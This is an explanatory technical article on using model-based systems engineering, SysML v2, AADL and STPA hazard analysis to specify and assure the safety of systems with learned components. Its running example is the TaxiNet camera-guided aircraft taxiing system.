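# Model-based engineering for specifying and assuring the safety of AI systems

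## System models, safety requirements and learned components

Model-based systems engineering is a way of developing complicated machines, such as aircraft, cars and robots, using a structured description that a computer can read. The older practice spreads that description across text documents, spreadsheets and drawings, which become inconsistent as the design changes. The International Council on Systems Engineering, the field's professional body, defines the method as "the formalized application of modeling" to requirements, design, analysis, verification and validation, from the first concept through the later life of the system. The method is attractive for safety work because one structure can hold the parts of the machine, the statements of what it must never do and the evidence for each statement, with recorded links between them.

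Model-based engineering was developed for systems whose parts are designed by people. Many newer systems also contain parts whose behaviour is learned from data. These are most often neural networks, which are programs with many numerical settings, called weights, that an algorithm adjusts until the outputs match a set of examples. Engineers can easily include such a part in the system model, but it is much harder to specify what the part must do and to show that it does it.

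### Two meanings of "model"

Systems engineers and machine-learning engineers mean different things by "model". For a systems engineer, a model is a description. *What is a Model?*, an article by Friedenthal, Dori and Mordecai in the online Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK), collects several definitions, including a physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation of a system. An abstract description of this kind needs a modelling language, with rules for what one may write and a fixed meaning for every symbol. A sketch of boxes and arrows, for example, has no definite meaning until someone defines what an arrow stands for. Their companion article, *Types of Models*, separates descriptive content (the tree of parts, their connections, the test cases that verify each requirement) from analytical content, such as equations for an aircraft's position and speed over time.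 A system model can contain both. A simulation, by contrast, is a program that runs the equations forward in time.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) defines a machine learning model as a mapping *f* from an input space *X* to an output space *Y*, which a learning algorithm constructs from training data. The mapping runs aboard the aircraft as one of its parts, rather than describing the aircraft.

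The word "model" alone therefore causes confusion on any project that has both, and more exact terms avoid this. A *system model* is a structured, machine-readable description of a system's parts, connections, behaviour and requirements. A *trained network* is a particular version of a neural network with fixed weights. A *learned component* is a part of the system whose behaviour came from fitting to data. Pai treats the trained network, the hardware and software that run it, and any processing just before and after it as one component. If the developers retrain, the system has the same learned component with a different trained network inside, which causes much of the difficulty described below.

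### An aircraft that taxis by camera

Boeing built TaxiNet, an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the ground without a pilot, for a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes its layout. A neural network estimates two numbers from each image taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing, and a handwritten controller turns them into a steering angle.

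One number is the cross-track error, the distance from the aircraft's nose wheel to the centre line, which is negative when the wheel is left of the line, as *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) specifies for a system of this kind. The other is the heading error, the angle between the direction the aircraft points and the direction of the line. The aircraft moves, the camera takes another image, and the cycle repeats. A wrong estimate therefore affects later images as well as the current output, because it changes how the aircraft moves.

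Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, give two safety limits from their industrial partner. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, because beyond that it has left the taxiway. It must also stay within 35 degrees of the line's direction, because it would be hard to manoeuvre back from a sharper angle.

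TaxiNet is a simple prototype not intended for service. It remains a common test case because it is small enough to analyse completely but realistic enough to fail in interesting ways. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) used a newly trained network of a different design for the same task.

### From a hazard to an argument

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for the hazard analysis method STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), starts with losses. A loss is anything that the people concerned would find unacceptable, such as a death, a damaged aircraft or a failed mission. A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in worst-case surroundings. One of the handbook's examples fits the taxiing aircraft exactly: the aircraft leaves its designated taxiway. This may be harmless if the grass is firm and empty, but it could cause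 a loss if there is a ditch or a fuel truck. The hazard is defined by where the aircraft goes because the designers can control that, but not where the truck is.

A broken camera is a possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard in this sense. Leveson and Thomas warn that analysts who list causes at this stage easily overlook less obvious ones. Civil aviation uses the term "failure conditions" instead, which Pai treats as a synonym for hazards.

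Negating the hazard gives a *safety constraint*, which here is that the aircraft must not leave the designated taxiway. The constraint should not specify how to achieve this. Requiring the aircraft to carry a second camera, for example, would be a design decision that might be a poor one.

A *requirement* is a statement, assigned to the system or one of its parts, that somebody can check as met or not met. Adding a quantity and a bound turns the safety constraint into a requirement that the absolute value of the cross-track error be at most 8 metres at every moment of taxiing. SEBoK's *System Verification* lists the qualities of a good requirement, including being unambiguous, singular, feasible, traceable and verifiable. The 35-degree limit is a separate requirement to keep each one singular, since a test run can satisfy one limit and break the other. Both limits concern the aircraft's true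 position, so the aircraft breaks the requirement if its nose wheel is 9 metres from the line, even if the network's estimate is 2 metres.

The network does not steer, so it cannot meet that requirement alone. Its own requirement has to be about its outputs. A crude example, with invented figures, would be that on daylight images the estimated cross-track error must lie within 1 metre of the true one. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculate such component requirements from the controller and the aircraft's motion, and find that some wrong estimates are harmless.

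Fremont and colleagues tested the system in a flight simulator. For each run they set the time of day, the clouds, the rain and the aircraft's starting position, let the system steer for 30 seconds, and recorded how far the aircraft strayed from the line. They required it to stay within 1.5 metres, which was tighter than the safety limit, because Boeing wanted the aircraft to track the line accurately as well as stay on the pavement.

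To show from test results that the aircraft is safe, someone has to argue that simulated images resemble real ones, that the tested conditions cover those in service, and that a network which meets its requirement will, together with this controller, keep the aircraft on the taxiway. An *assurance case* is that argument in structured form, with the evidence attached. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) studied a taxiing system of the same kind and distinguished two claims that such a case might contain. The safety claim is that the aircraft does not veer off the sides of the runway. The reliability claim is that it stays within 2 metres of the centre line, an objective that came from professional pilots. An aircraft 3 metres from the centre line would fail the reliability claim but still meet the safety claim, because it would still be on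 the runway.

*Traceability* is the ability to follow these connections in both directions. An engineer can trace a run that ended 9 metres off the line up to the requirement it broke, then to the safety constraint, the hazard and the losses. The engineer can also trace down from the hazard and find a requirement that no test covers. Leveson and Thomas record these links only as bracketed labels after each hazard and constraint. A system model stores them as several kinds of relation, which software can search.

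### Verification, validation and the V

NASA's systems engineering handbook describes *verification* as proof that a product complies with each "shall" statement in its requirements, and *validation* as a demonstration that it does its intended job in its intended environment. For the taxiing aircraft, verification measures whether it stays within 8 metres, while validation asks whether 8 metres is the right limit. If the distance is measured from the nose wheel, the main wheels, which are set further apart, could reach the edge of the pavement while the nose wheel is still inside the limit. Testing against the 8-metre limit would not reveal this problem.

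Leveson and Thomas describe how a gap of this sort destroyed the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through sensors on the legs. These sensors gave false signals as the legs unfolded. Engineers knew about this noise, but the software requirements did not mention it, and the software stopped the engines 40 metres above the ground even though no component had broken.

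Engineers commonly arrange this work in a V. They work down the left arm from users' needs to requirements on the whole system, then on its subsystems, then on single components. They build the components at the bottom, then assemble them up the right arm, testing each level against the requirements at the same height on the left. For example, they test a component against its own requirements and use a taxiing trial to check the 8-metre limit. *Vee Life Cycle Model*, by Fairley, Forsberg and colleagues, describes the core as a sequence of plans, specifications and products, each of which the project freezes and puts under change control before moving on. Validation continues throughout, as users and customers review the unfinished system. According to *The V‐Model*, the scheme probably emerged in the 1960s, and the software engineer Barry Boehm used it in a 1979 paper to stress verification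 and validation.

The V-model relies on engineers being able to design each component to meet its requirements and explain how the design does so.

### What changes when a part is learned

Using a learned component doesn't change the upper part of the chain. An aircraft on the grass is a hazard whether a pilot, a handwritten program or a neural network steered it there. Learned components start to cause problems one level down.

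**No written design connects a network's requirements to its behaviour.** When the controller fails a test, an engineer can open its code, find the rule that chose the wrong steering angle and compare it with the requirement behind it. The network in the system that Asaadi and colleagues studied has more than two million adjustable parameters, and nobody can point to the ones that implement "estimate the distance correctly at dusk". Păsăreanu and colleagues also observe that developers typically train these networks on labelled data without formal requirements, so engineers often have no such requirement to compare the behaviour with. Engineers can find many faults in ordinary software by reading its design, but they find few this way in a network, so they rely mostly on tests and on checks during operation.

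Fremont and colleagues ran the original TaxiNet more than 4,000 times from random starting points up to 8 metres off the centreline and up to 30 degrees off its direction. They relaxed the requirement to allow for these starts, giving the aircraft 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the line, after which it had to stay there. It did so in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%. The starts were deliberately difficult, so these results overstate how often the system would fail in ordinary taxiing. When the team repeated the failed runs using the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimates, the system passed every time, which showed that the failures came from the estimates and not the controller.

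Some causes were easy to guess, such as dim light in the early morning and a crossing runway that hides the painted markings. A less obvious cause was the aircraft's own shadow, which moved across the picture on clear afternoons and made performance rise and fall. The swings disappeared when shadows were switched off in the simulator. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) reports that the camera, mounted on the right wing, sees different amounts of runway from mirror-image positions on either side of the line, and that the network's errors also differ between the two sides. No engineer wrote a rule about shadows or about left and right, so a review of the written design would not have revealed these problems.

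**Engineers expect errors at some rate.** A trained network that no longer learns is deterministic, as Pai points out: the same image always gives the same answer, right or wrong. Chance comes in through the images the aircraft happens to meet. Pai defines the probability of failure accordingly,

$$\Pr(f(x) \neq y) = \sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr\nolimits_X(x),$$

where *y* is the correct answer for the input *x*, the term $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 if the network gets *x* wrong and 0 otherwise, and $\Pr_X(x)$ is how often *x* occurs. The figure thus belongs to the network and its surroundings together. Suppose a network errs on 20% of images with a strong shadow and on 1% of the rest. Where a tenth of all images have such a shadow, it fails on 2.9% of them. At a sunnier airport, where the share is four tenths, the same network with the same weights fails on 8.6%.

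An error rate also doesn't show how errors cluster. One bad estimate among good ones may have no effect, because the controller corrects its steering at the next image. But successive images are similar, so a shadow that causes the network to make an error in one frame will probably cause errors in the following frames.

Aviation has little experience with assigning failure probabilities to software. Pai explains that the prevailing guidelines deliberately avoid them and instead require more rigorous development when a fault would have worse consequences. Hardware must also meet a numerical target. Pai expects that learned components will have to meet both kinds of requirement.

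**Retraining to fix one behaviour can change others.** A programmer who corrects one rule in the controller can usually work out which other behaviour depends on it. Training adjusts the network's weights together, so the effects aren't confined to the behaviour being corrected. Fremont and colleagues retrained TaxiNet on new images from a wide range of conditions, and the share of successful runs rose from 55% to 82%. The network was still weak at the runway crossing, so they trained it further with extra images of the crossing. This lowered its success rate to 73%, while the same amount of extra training with general images raised it to 85%. A network trained from scratch with more weight on the crossing and the start of the runway did best overall, at 86%, but did worse than its predecessors along the rest of the runway.

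These results come from one small network in one simulator, and the paper suggests that larger training sets would probably help. The size of the setbacks may not carry over to other systems. In any system, though, a test result holds for the trained network that produced it. After retraining, the old results are evidence about a network that is no longer on the aircraft, even though the component has the same name in the system model.

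Engineering practice has not caught up with this. Baras, Damera and colleagues (2026) write in *IDDMBSE*, a proposal to add data-driven steps throughout the V-model, that industry still plugs learned subsystems into a model-based framework as black boxes and adds the architecture and assurance argument afterwards. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review of computer replicas of physical systems, lists as an open research question how to keep requirements, architecture and component performance traceable when a component's behaviour and failures depend on data.

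## How a system model describes a learned component

Engineers write system models in modelling languages, which mostly offer the same basic elements. A *part* is a piece of the system, such as the camera, the learned component or the controller. A *port* is a point where a part exchanges something with other parts, and a *connection* joins two ports. *States* describe what a part is doing, such as steering by camera or waiting for the pilot, and *transitions* describe what moves it from one state to another. A *constraint* is an expression that is either true or false, such as "the distance is at most 8 metres". The languages differ in how they attach requirements to these elements and in how much of the model a computer can check.

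### SysML and AADL

The most widely used language for system models is the Systems Modeling Language (SysML), which belongs to the Object Management Group (OMG), a standards consortium. *SysML Version 2* (de Koning, 2022) explains that SysML version 1 is a profile of UML, an older language for designing software. A profile adds new labels to the elements of an existing language, so an aircraft in SysML version 1 is technically a software class with the label "block". Engineers mostly build these models by drawing diagrams.

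Version 1 handles requirements awkwardly. *Towards Formalising Stakeholder Context using SysML v2* (Harrison, Carlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a choice between a text requirement, which people can read, and a constraint block, which holds equations that a tool can use. An engineer who wants both for the taxiing aircraft has to write "shall stay within 8 metres" in one place and the inequality in another, and keep the two consistent. *Constructing true model-based requirements in sysml* (2019) proposes modelling every requirement as a transformation of inputs into outputs, which would replace the text requirement altogether.

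SysML version 2 is built on the Kernel Modeling Language (KerML) instead of UML, and KerML gives the language's elements a formal meaning. An engineer can write the model as text, draw it, or do both, and other programs can read and change it through a standard interface. A requirement is now a kind of constraint, so a single element holds both the requirement's text and its constraint expression. PTC, which sells a SysML tool, describes requirements in its documentation as resolving to true or false.

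The Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL), published by the aerospace and automotive standards body SAE International, has a narrower purpose than SysML. It describes embedded computers and their software, using fixed categories such as processors, memories, buses and threads instead of SysML's general-purpose parts. A thread is software that the processor runs on a schedule, and the engineer states how often it runs, how long it takes and when it must finish. Analysis tools use these figures to calculate whether the hardware can run the software on time.

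This matters for a learned component because more accurate networks are often slower. Suppose, with invented figures, that the camera takes an image every 100 milliseconds, and that for each image the network needs 70 milliseconds and the controller needs 20 on the same processor. Both finish before the next image arrives. If a retrained network has more layers and needs 90 milliseconds, the total is 110, and the processor falls behind even though each estimate has improved. An AADL model with up-to-date timings would show this overload before anyone ran the aircraft.

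AADL also has an extension for error behaviour. The engineer lists the errors a part can produce, such as a missing, late or wrong value, and can give each one a probability. A tool then traces the errors along the connections to the parts they reach. For TaxiNet, it would show that a wrong estimate can become a wrong steering angle. Researchers who study learned components often choose AADL because of two other extensions, AGREE for contracts and Resolute for assurance arguments.

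The two languages are also growing closer. In OMG's *Object Management Group Approves Final Adoption of the SysML V2 Specification* (2025), the toolmaker Ellidiss describes its work on a library that brings AADL's concepts into SysML version 2.

### Where SysML version 2 stands

The team that wrote version 2 started work in December 2017, according to OMG's *SST AIAA Award*. OMG announced final adoption in July 2025 and published the formal specification that September (OMG, 2025). Work on an ISO/IEC edition began in April 2026, according to *Information technology*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN. OMG launched exams for practitioners in June 2026 (OMG, 2026).

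Most existing models are still in SysML version 1, which Baras and colleagues describe as the dominant language. The US defence department's *Systems Modeling Language Version 2 Transition Guidance* (Office of Systems Engineering & Architecture, 2026) advises its programmes to plan the move, learn the text notation and the interface, and run a pilot first. OMG publishes an official translation from version 1 to version 2. In *The model of the SysMLv1 to v2 transformation shall be improved*, an issue filed from Airbus, Bernard (2026) complains that the translation's many redundant rules make it hard to understand and maintain. A task force is preparing version 2.1.

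### Drawings, simulations and digital twins

A SysML diagram is a view of an underlying model. An engineer can delete a box from one diagram and leave the part in the model, where it still appears in other diagrams and in searches. The diagram's symbols get their fixed meaning from what *The Language of SysML v2 under the Magnifying Glass* calls a semantic mapping. A drawing program has no such mapping, so it lets a user connect a camera to a fuel pipe.

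A system model may supply a simulation with inputs, such as the parts and their settings, but the simulator still needs equations of motion and, for TaxiNet, a way to produce realistic pictures.

A digital twin is a replica of one particular machine, kept up to date with measurements from that machine. SysML version 2 can also name a particular machine, as in the OMG beta specification's example of an individual test plane making an individual flight. That does not make the model a digital twin, because the model does not change when the real plane's tyres wear down.

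### A fragment for the taxiing aircraft

The following SysML version 2 text is an illustration. It describes the camera, the learned component and the controller, together with the 8-metre requirement.

```
package Taxiing {
    private import ScalarValues::*;

    item def Image;
    port def ImagePort { out item image : Image; }
    port def EstimatePort {
        out attribute crossTrack : Real;
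        out attribute heading : Real;
    }

    part def Camera { port images : ImagePort; }
    part def PoseEstimator {
        port images : ~ImagePort;
        port estimates : EstimatePort;
    }
    part def Controller { port estimates : ~EstimatePort; }

    part def Aircraft {
        attribute trueCrossTrack : Real;
        attribute steeringByCamera : Boolean;
        part camera : Camera;
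        part estimator : PoseEstimator;
        part controller : Controller;
        connect camera.images to estimator.images;
        connect estimator.estimates to controller.estimates;
    }

    requirement def StayOnTaxiway {
        doc /* The nose wheel shall stay within
               8 metres of the centre line. */
        subject aircraft : Aircraft;
        assume constraint { aircraft.steeringByCamera }
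        require constraint {
            aircraft.trueCrossTrack >= -8.0 and
            aircraft.trueCrossTrack <= 8.0
        }
    }

    part testAircraft : Aircraft;
    requirement stayOnTaxiway : StayOnTaxiway;
    satisfy stayOnTaxiway by testAircraft;
}
```

The `package` line groups everything under one name, and the `import` line makes basic types available, including real numbers and true-or-false values. `item def Image` defines an image as something that can flow between parts. The two `port def` blocks define one kind of port that carries an image and another that carries the two estimates. The word `out` gives the direction.

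Each `part def` describes a kind of part and its ports. `PoseEstimator` is the learned component. The tilde in `~ImagePort` reverses the port's direction, so the camera sends images and the estimator receives them. In the same way, the estimator sends the two numbers and the controller receives them.

The aircraft has two attributes, its true distance from the centre line and whether the camera system is steering. The three `part` lines place a camera, an estimator and a controller in the aircraft, and the two `connect` lines join their ports. The keyword `def` distinguishes a kind of part from its use in a particular place. An aircraft with a camera on each wing would have one camera definition and two uses of it.

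In the requirement, the `doc` line holds the sentence for human readers, and `subject` names the thing that must meet the requirement. The `assume` line gives a condition that is "not verified but relied upon" (Wei, *SysML v2 Series / Module 5*), so the requirement doesn't apply when a pilot is steering the aircraft. The `require` block gives the condition that must hold, using the aircraft's true position rather than the network's estimate.

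The last three lines introduce a particular use of the aircraft and of the requirement, and state that the aircraft satisfies the requirement. The `satisfy` line records an engineer's claim without testing it, so the text would be equally valid if the aircraft repeatedly left the taxiway.

The rules for assumptions are still being corrected. Seidewitz (2025), in *Constraint checkRequirementUsageSubrequirementSpecialization needs to exclude assumed requirements*, points out an error that occurs when an assumption is itself a full requirement. For example, an engineer might assume that the airport meets its own requirement to keep the centre line painted. The current rule would also make the aircraft responsible for meeting that requirement. The fragment avoids the problem because its assumption is a plain constraint.

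### What the fragment leaves out

Fremont and colleagues produced several versions of TaxiNet, with success rates from 55% to 86% in their tests. The same fragment describes every version equally well because it gives the estimator's inputs and outputs, which stayed the same, but omits the weights that differed between them.

An engineer could add a line such as `attribute networkVersion : String`. This would help a human reader, but the language treats it as ordinary text. It has no rule that a new version makes the old test results out of date. Training data has the same problem. From a link to a folder of images alone, a tool cannot determine which airports and times of day the images cover, or whether some of them also appear in the tests.

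Error rates are harder to add, because the same network can fail more often at a sunnier airport, so a single rate for the estimator would be wrong at some airports. The fragment also gives the distance estimate and the true distance the same type, `Real`, so it doesn't show that the estimate is a measurement with an error.

Engineers can describe all of this in SysML if each team invents its own labels. However, general-purpose tools cannot interpret those labels, and two suppliers' models may use the same label for different things. Researchers have therefore proposed shared extensions.

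### Describing the surroundings

Nolte and Maurer (2025), in *Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance*, propose SysML profiles for automated driving. They first record the field's concepts and the relations between them in an ontology. For instance, pedestrians and the automated car are traffic participants, traffic participants appear in scenes, and a scenario is a sequence of scenes over time. Each concept then becomes a label in the modelling language, with a link back to the ontology.

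A simpler method would be a library, in which "vehicle" is an ordinary block that engineers copy and adapt. Nolte and Maurer prefer the profile because its labels use the words of driving experts, who often find SysML's general terms hard to follow. Their paper demonstrates the profile by modelling an example scenario, but does not measure whether experts make fewer mistakes with it.

Their profile describes the world around the car, not the network inside it. This is still useful for a learned component because the component's error rate depends on its surroundings. A similar profile for taxiing could include labels for shadows, crossing runways and worn paint. An engineer could then give the estimator a separate error rate for each condition instead of a single overall rate.

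The French research programme Confiance.ai models the work of the engineers. *MBSE to Support Engineering of Trustworthy AI-Based Critical Systems*, by Awadid, Robert and Langlois, uses an adapted version of the modelling tool Capella to set out the steps for developing and checking a learned component. Its example is evaluating robustness, meaning how far a network's behaviour changes when its inputs are disturbed. Engineers test with disturbed data first, and attempt a mathematical proof only if the tests go well, because proofs require a lot of resources. The programme had tried individual methods on real cases, but not yet the whole sequence.

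### Describing uncertainty

*Uncertainty Modeling for SysML v2* (Zhang, Li and Yue, 2026) adds uncertainty labels to the language, taken from another OMG standard, Precise Semantics for Uncertainty Modeling. An engineer marks part of the model as a belief, attaches an uncertainty to it, and names the source of that uncertainty. Each uncertainty has a kind, such as whether an event will happen or what a value will be. Other labels record its nature, either chance in the world or a lack of knowledge, and the extent to which more work could reduce it.

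One example is a cruise control that keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. The model marks the cameras and laser sensors as sources of uncertainty because their data may be imprecise, and the radars because something may block them. The decision-making part waits for a signal from perception, and the model has two transitions from this waiting state. If the radar is clear, the signal arrives and the system makes a decision. If something blocks the radar, a case that an ordinary model could easily leave out, the system keeps waiting. The engineer has attached a high-impact collision risk to that transition.

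The example is also limited because it labels the sensors as sources but not the step that interprets their data. TaxiNet's trouble with shadows arose in that step, when the network misinterpreted an accurate picture. An engineer would need to mark the estimator itself as a source, which the notation permits but does not prompt. The error rate would still have to come from tests.

Zhang and colleagues tried the extension on seven cases from the literature and judged it expressive enough for all of them. They also think it could help engineers discover further uncertainties and follow them through a system, but they say this needs evidence.

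### A data-driven loop at each step

The IDDMBSE method from Baras and colleagues changes the engineering process as well as the notation. In ordinary model-based work, engineers describe a system's structure and behaviour, decide which part does what, assign requirements, compare designs and check the result. IDDMBSE adds data to each of these steps. Descriptions of structure and behaviour include learned components with their training data and uncertainty profiles. When engineers compare designs, they use simulations where equations are inadequate.

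In this method, engineers first divide the requirements into those they can check by calculation and those that need an experiment. They use calculation to discard designs that clearly fail, then simulate only the rest. For the taxiing aircraft, they could use arithmetic to rule out a camera whose view is too narrow to see the line from 8 metres away, but they would need an experiment to find out how well the network interprets images from the remaining cameras.

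Three programs carry this out. PERFECT turns the SysML description into settings for a robot's software, runs the simulations and sends the measurements back to the model. TRADES-X compares designs, and VERITAS combines proofs, test statistics and run-time monitors. PERFECT's library keeps a general component, such as a laser sensor described by its datasheet, separate from the software that implements it on a given robot. The same separation would suit a learned component, because its place in the aircraft stays fixed when a newly trained network replaces the old one.

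Baras and colleagues demonstrate the method on a ground robot in simulated rough terrain, with tasks that include choosing sensors, planning paths and checking behaviour. The tools use SysML version 1, and the team describes this connection as brittle because it depends on the modelling program's graphical interface. They plan to move to version 2, which lets programs access the model directly.

### When language models write the system model

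All these extensions give engineers more to write, but large language models can produce SysML version 2 because it is text. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement*, LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues (2026) gave each of four language models 151 plain-English descriptions of systems and asked for SysML. They checked each of the 604 results with SysIDE, a commercial tool, and returned any error messages to the language model for another attempt.

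SysIDE accepted 51% of the first attempts. The share rose to 84% after one round of corrections and 94% after two, and no case needed more than seven. First-attempt acceptance ranged from 39% for Mistral Large to 83% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer versions have since replaced all four language models tested, so the first-attempt figures are probably out of date. The error messages may stay useful for longer, since every language model reached 100% with them.

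The experiment's grammar check tests only the form of the text, such as whether each bracket has a partner. SysIDE also checks the model as a whole, for example whether each name refers to something that exists. Of the 369 first attempts that passed the grammar check, 60 failed the SysIDE check. LaVoie and colleagues did not test whether the accepted models described the right system, and very few of those models contained any requirements.

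Al-Shami, Vepsäläinen and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Semantic Fault Localization in INCOSE SysML v2*, study models that compile but make no physical sense, such as one that gives a vehicle's total mass the type "force". They automatically introduced faults into 256 valid files and kept 1,402 faulty versions that the compiler still accepted. In 93% of these, the fault was a bad connection, such as one between a mechanical port and an electrical one. The compiler accepted these connections even though OMG's specification requires connected ports to match.

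The team then trained two small language models to repair the files, giving them the relevant physical rules along with the text. Before training, the models repaired under 3% of the physical faults. After training, they repaired 91% to 92% when writing a short patch for an engineer to review. Giving them the rules without training them made almost no difference.

That jump may overstate the benefit of training. A repair counted only if it matched the original file exactly, apart from comments and formatting, so an untrained language model scored nothing for a sensible repair that it wrote differently. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning the expected form of the answer. The faults were also artificial, and engineers' own mistakes may be more varied.

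Some errors would pass all of these checks. In TaxiNet, a negative distance means that the aircraft is left of the line. Suppose the estimator follows this convention but the controller's programmer believed that negative means right. Both ports carry a real number, the connection is valid, and the physical quantity and its unit agree, but each correction would steer the aircraft away from the line. To catch the error, someone has to write the convention into the model and compare both programs with it, or run the system and observe its behavior.

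### Whether system models pay off

The main objection to this modelling is that few people have measured its benefits. In a 2021 literature review, Kaitlin Henderson and Alejandro Salado sorted the claimed benefits of model-based systems engineering by whether somebody had measured them, observed them, merely perceived them, or repeated them from another source. Two thirds of the claimed benefits were merely perceived, and only two papers reported measurements.

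Researchers still often claim benefits for system models without measuring them. The Office of Systems Engineering & Architecture lists fewer errors and faster development among the advantages of SysML version 2, but gives no figures. Harrison and colleagues expect the language's precision to reduce misunderstandings, but leave testing this to future work. Baras and colleagues do cite about a tenfold saving in effort from combining equations with simulations when comparing designs, but the saving came from studies done outside model-based systems engineering, so it is not evidence for the system model.

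The drawbacks are easier to see. Nolte and Maurer mention the steep learning curve and the extra work of modelling, and Harrison and colleagues add that the text notation of version 2 makes it harder for newcomers. A model can also be incomplete without any tool detecting it, for example when it omits the aircraft's shadow because nobody thought of it.

Defenders of modelling can reply that a fair comparison is very hard to arrange. Nobody builds the same aircraft twice, once with a system model and once with documents, and organisations that adopt modelling differ from others in many ways. The lack of measurements is therefore weak evidence that the benefits are absent. Nolte and Maurer also make a narrower claim that is easier to defend, that models help keep engineering information consistent. The checks by LaVoie and colleagues support part of this claim, since SysIDE found broken references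 that a word processor would not have flagged. The checks do not show that projects with system models finish sooner or have fewer accidents.

A project could test the claim for a learned component on a small scale. It could replace the trained network and ask two groups of engineers, one using a system model and the other using documents, to list every test result that no longer applies. Comparing how long each group took and which results it missed would measure a benefit that matters directly for safety.

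## From hazards to safety constraints and operating conditions

Negating one hazard gave the limit that the whole aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line. Engineers still have to work out what the controller and the network must each do to keep it there. In STPA, they derive these constraints by treating safety as a control problem. On this view, accidents happen when a command is wrong for the situation, which is possible even when every part is working. The constraints also depend on the aircraft's surroundings, so engineers have to write those down too.

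### STPA for the taxiing aircraft

The following analysis is illustrative, and all its figures except the 8-metre limit are invented. It starts with two losses, injury to people (L-1) and damage to the aircraft (L-2), and the hazard named earlier, that the aircraft leaves its designated taxiway (H-1).

Next, the analyst draws the *control structure*, a diagram of feedback loops. In each loop a controller sends commands, called *control actions*, to a process and receives feedback about the result. The taxiing controller sends a steering angle to the nose wheel, the aircraft moves, and the camera and network return an estimate of its new position. In a second loop above this one, the pilot watches the taxiway and can switch the system off.

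Leveson and Thomas use the term *process model* for the information on which a controller bases its commands. Here the process model consists of the network's two estimates. The network supplies feedback and issues no commands, so its errors are dangerous only if they affect what the controller does. If a network turned images directly into steering angles, it would be the controller, and the next step would apply to its outputs.

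A system model already contains much of the control structure, but the SysML fragment in the previous section ends at the controller's input, so it has no steering command to analyse. Its connections also don't show which flows are commands and which are feedback.

The third step is to look for *unsafe control actions*. A command can be unsafe in four ways, and inverting each unsafe action gives a constraint on the controller.

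| How the command is unsafe | Unsafe control action | Constraint on the controller |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | It gives no correction while the aircraft is more than 2 metres from the line and moving away | It must steer back towards the line in that situation |
| The controller gives it | It steers left while the aircraft is more than 2 metres left of the line | It must not steer further away from the line |
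| It comes too early, too late or out of order | It starts to correct when too little pavement remains for the turn | It must start within 1 second of the aircraft passing 2 metres |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | It keeps turning right after the aircraft has come back to the line | It must straighten the wheel as the aircraft lines up |

Each entry includes the circumstances, because a left turn is safe on one side of the taxiway and dangerous on the other. These are the aircraft's true circumstances, not the estimated ones. As with hazards, Leveson and Thomas keep causes out of the entries, so "steers left because it wrongly places the aircraft on the right" would not be acceptable.

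In the fourth step, the analyst looks for those causes by working backwards from each unsafe action to *loss scenarios*. Suppose the controller steers left when the aircraft is already left of the line. The controller's hardware may have failed, its program may use the wrong sign convention, or its process model may be wrong. The aircraft can leave the taxiway even after a correct command, for example if the steering jams, so the analyst also has to check the path from the controller to the wheel.

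A process model can be wrong even when nothing has broken. In one of the handbook's examples, an automatic brake controller fails to brake after landing. The measured wheel speed can briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid system is operating, and the controller takes this to mean that the aircraft has stopped. In a similar scenario for the taxiing aircraft, the nose wheel is 3 metres left of the line and there is a shadow across the markings. The network outputs +1, meaning 1 metre to the right, so the controller steers left, which would be the correct response if the estimate were accurate.

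This scenario leads to a constraint on the network's estimate:

> While the camera system is steering and the nose wheel is more than 2 metres from the centre line, the estimated cross-track error must not have the wrong sign for more than five images in a row.

At ten images a second, the constraint allows half a second of wrong signs. In that time, an aircraft moving at 5 metres per second, at 20 degrees to the line, drifts about 0.9 metres further out. However, a network that gave five wrong signs, one right sign and then five more wrong ones would satisfy the constraint and could still take the aircraft onto the grass. An engineer would also have to limit the share of wrong signs over a longer period.

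### Guide words and fault trees

Analysts reach the network sooner with guide-word methods, because these methods start from the information that passes between parts. One of them, SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), has five guide words. *Omission* means that the information never arrives, and *commission* means that it arrives when it was not required. *Early* and *late* mean that it arrives at the wrong time, and *value* means that its content is wrong.

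For the position estimate, "omission" would cover a crashed processor, and "commission" would cover an estimate computed from an image with no centre line. "Late" applies to an estimate that arrives after the controller has chosen an angle. The shadow error comes under "value", as do most errors typical of a network, because the network outputs a number for any image. "Value" prompts the analyst to consider wrong estimates but does not identify which images will cause them.

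The two approaches can be used together. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, studied a two-armed robot that holds patients with little upper-body strength in position for a breast X-ray. They applied the guide words to each of the eight steps of the procedure and used STPA to analyse mistakes by radiographers and patients. This analysis led them to refine 19 requirements and add seven, including a waiting period after any change in the patient's posture. Many of the hazards came from bad timing or people misreading the robot's state rather than broken parts. Because they used STPA only for human actions, their results don't show which method finds more hazards.

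A fault tree starts with an unwanted event, such as the aircraft leaving the taxiway, and branches down through "and" and "or" gates to basic failures, each with a probability. This suits parts that break at random. If a camera fails on one trip in a thousand, and a second camera fails independently at the same rate, both will fail on about one trip in a million. But if both cameras feed copies of the same trained network, a low sun could produce a wrong estimate from each. No part has failed, and the errors are not independent, so multiplying their probabilities gives a far too low probability that both estimates are wrong.

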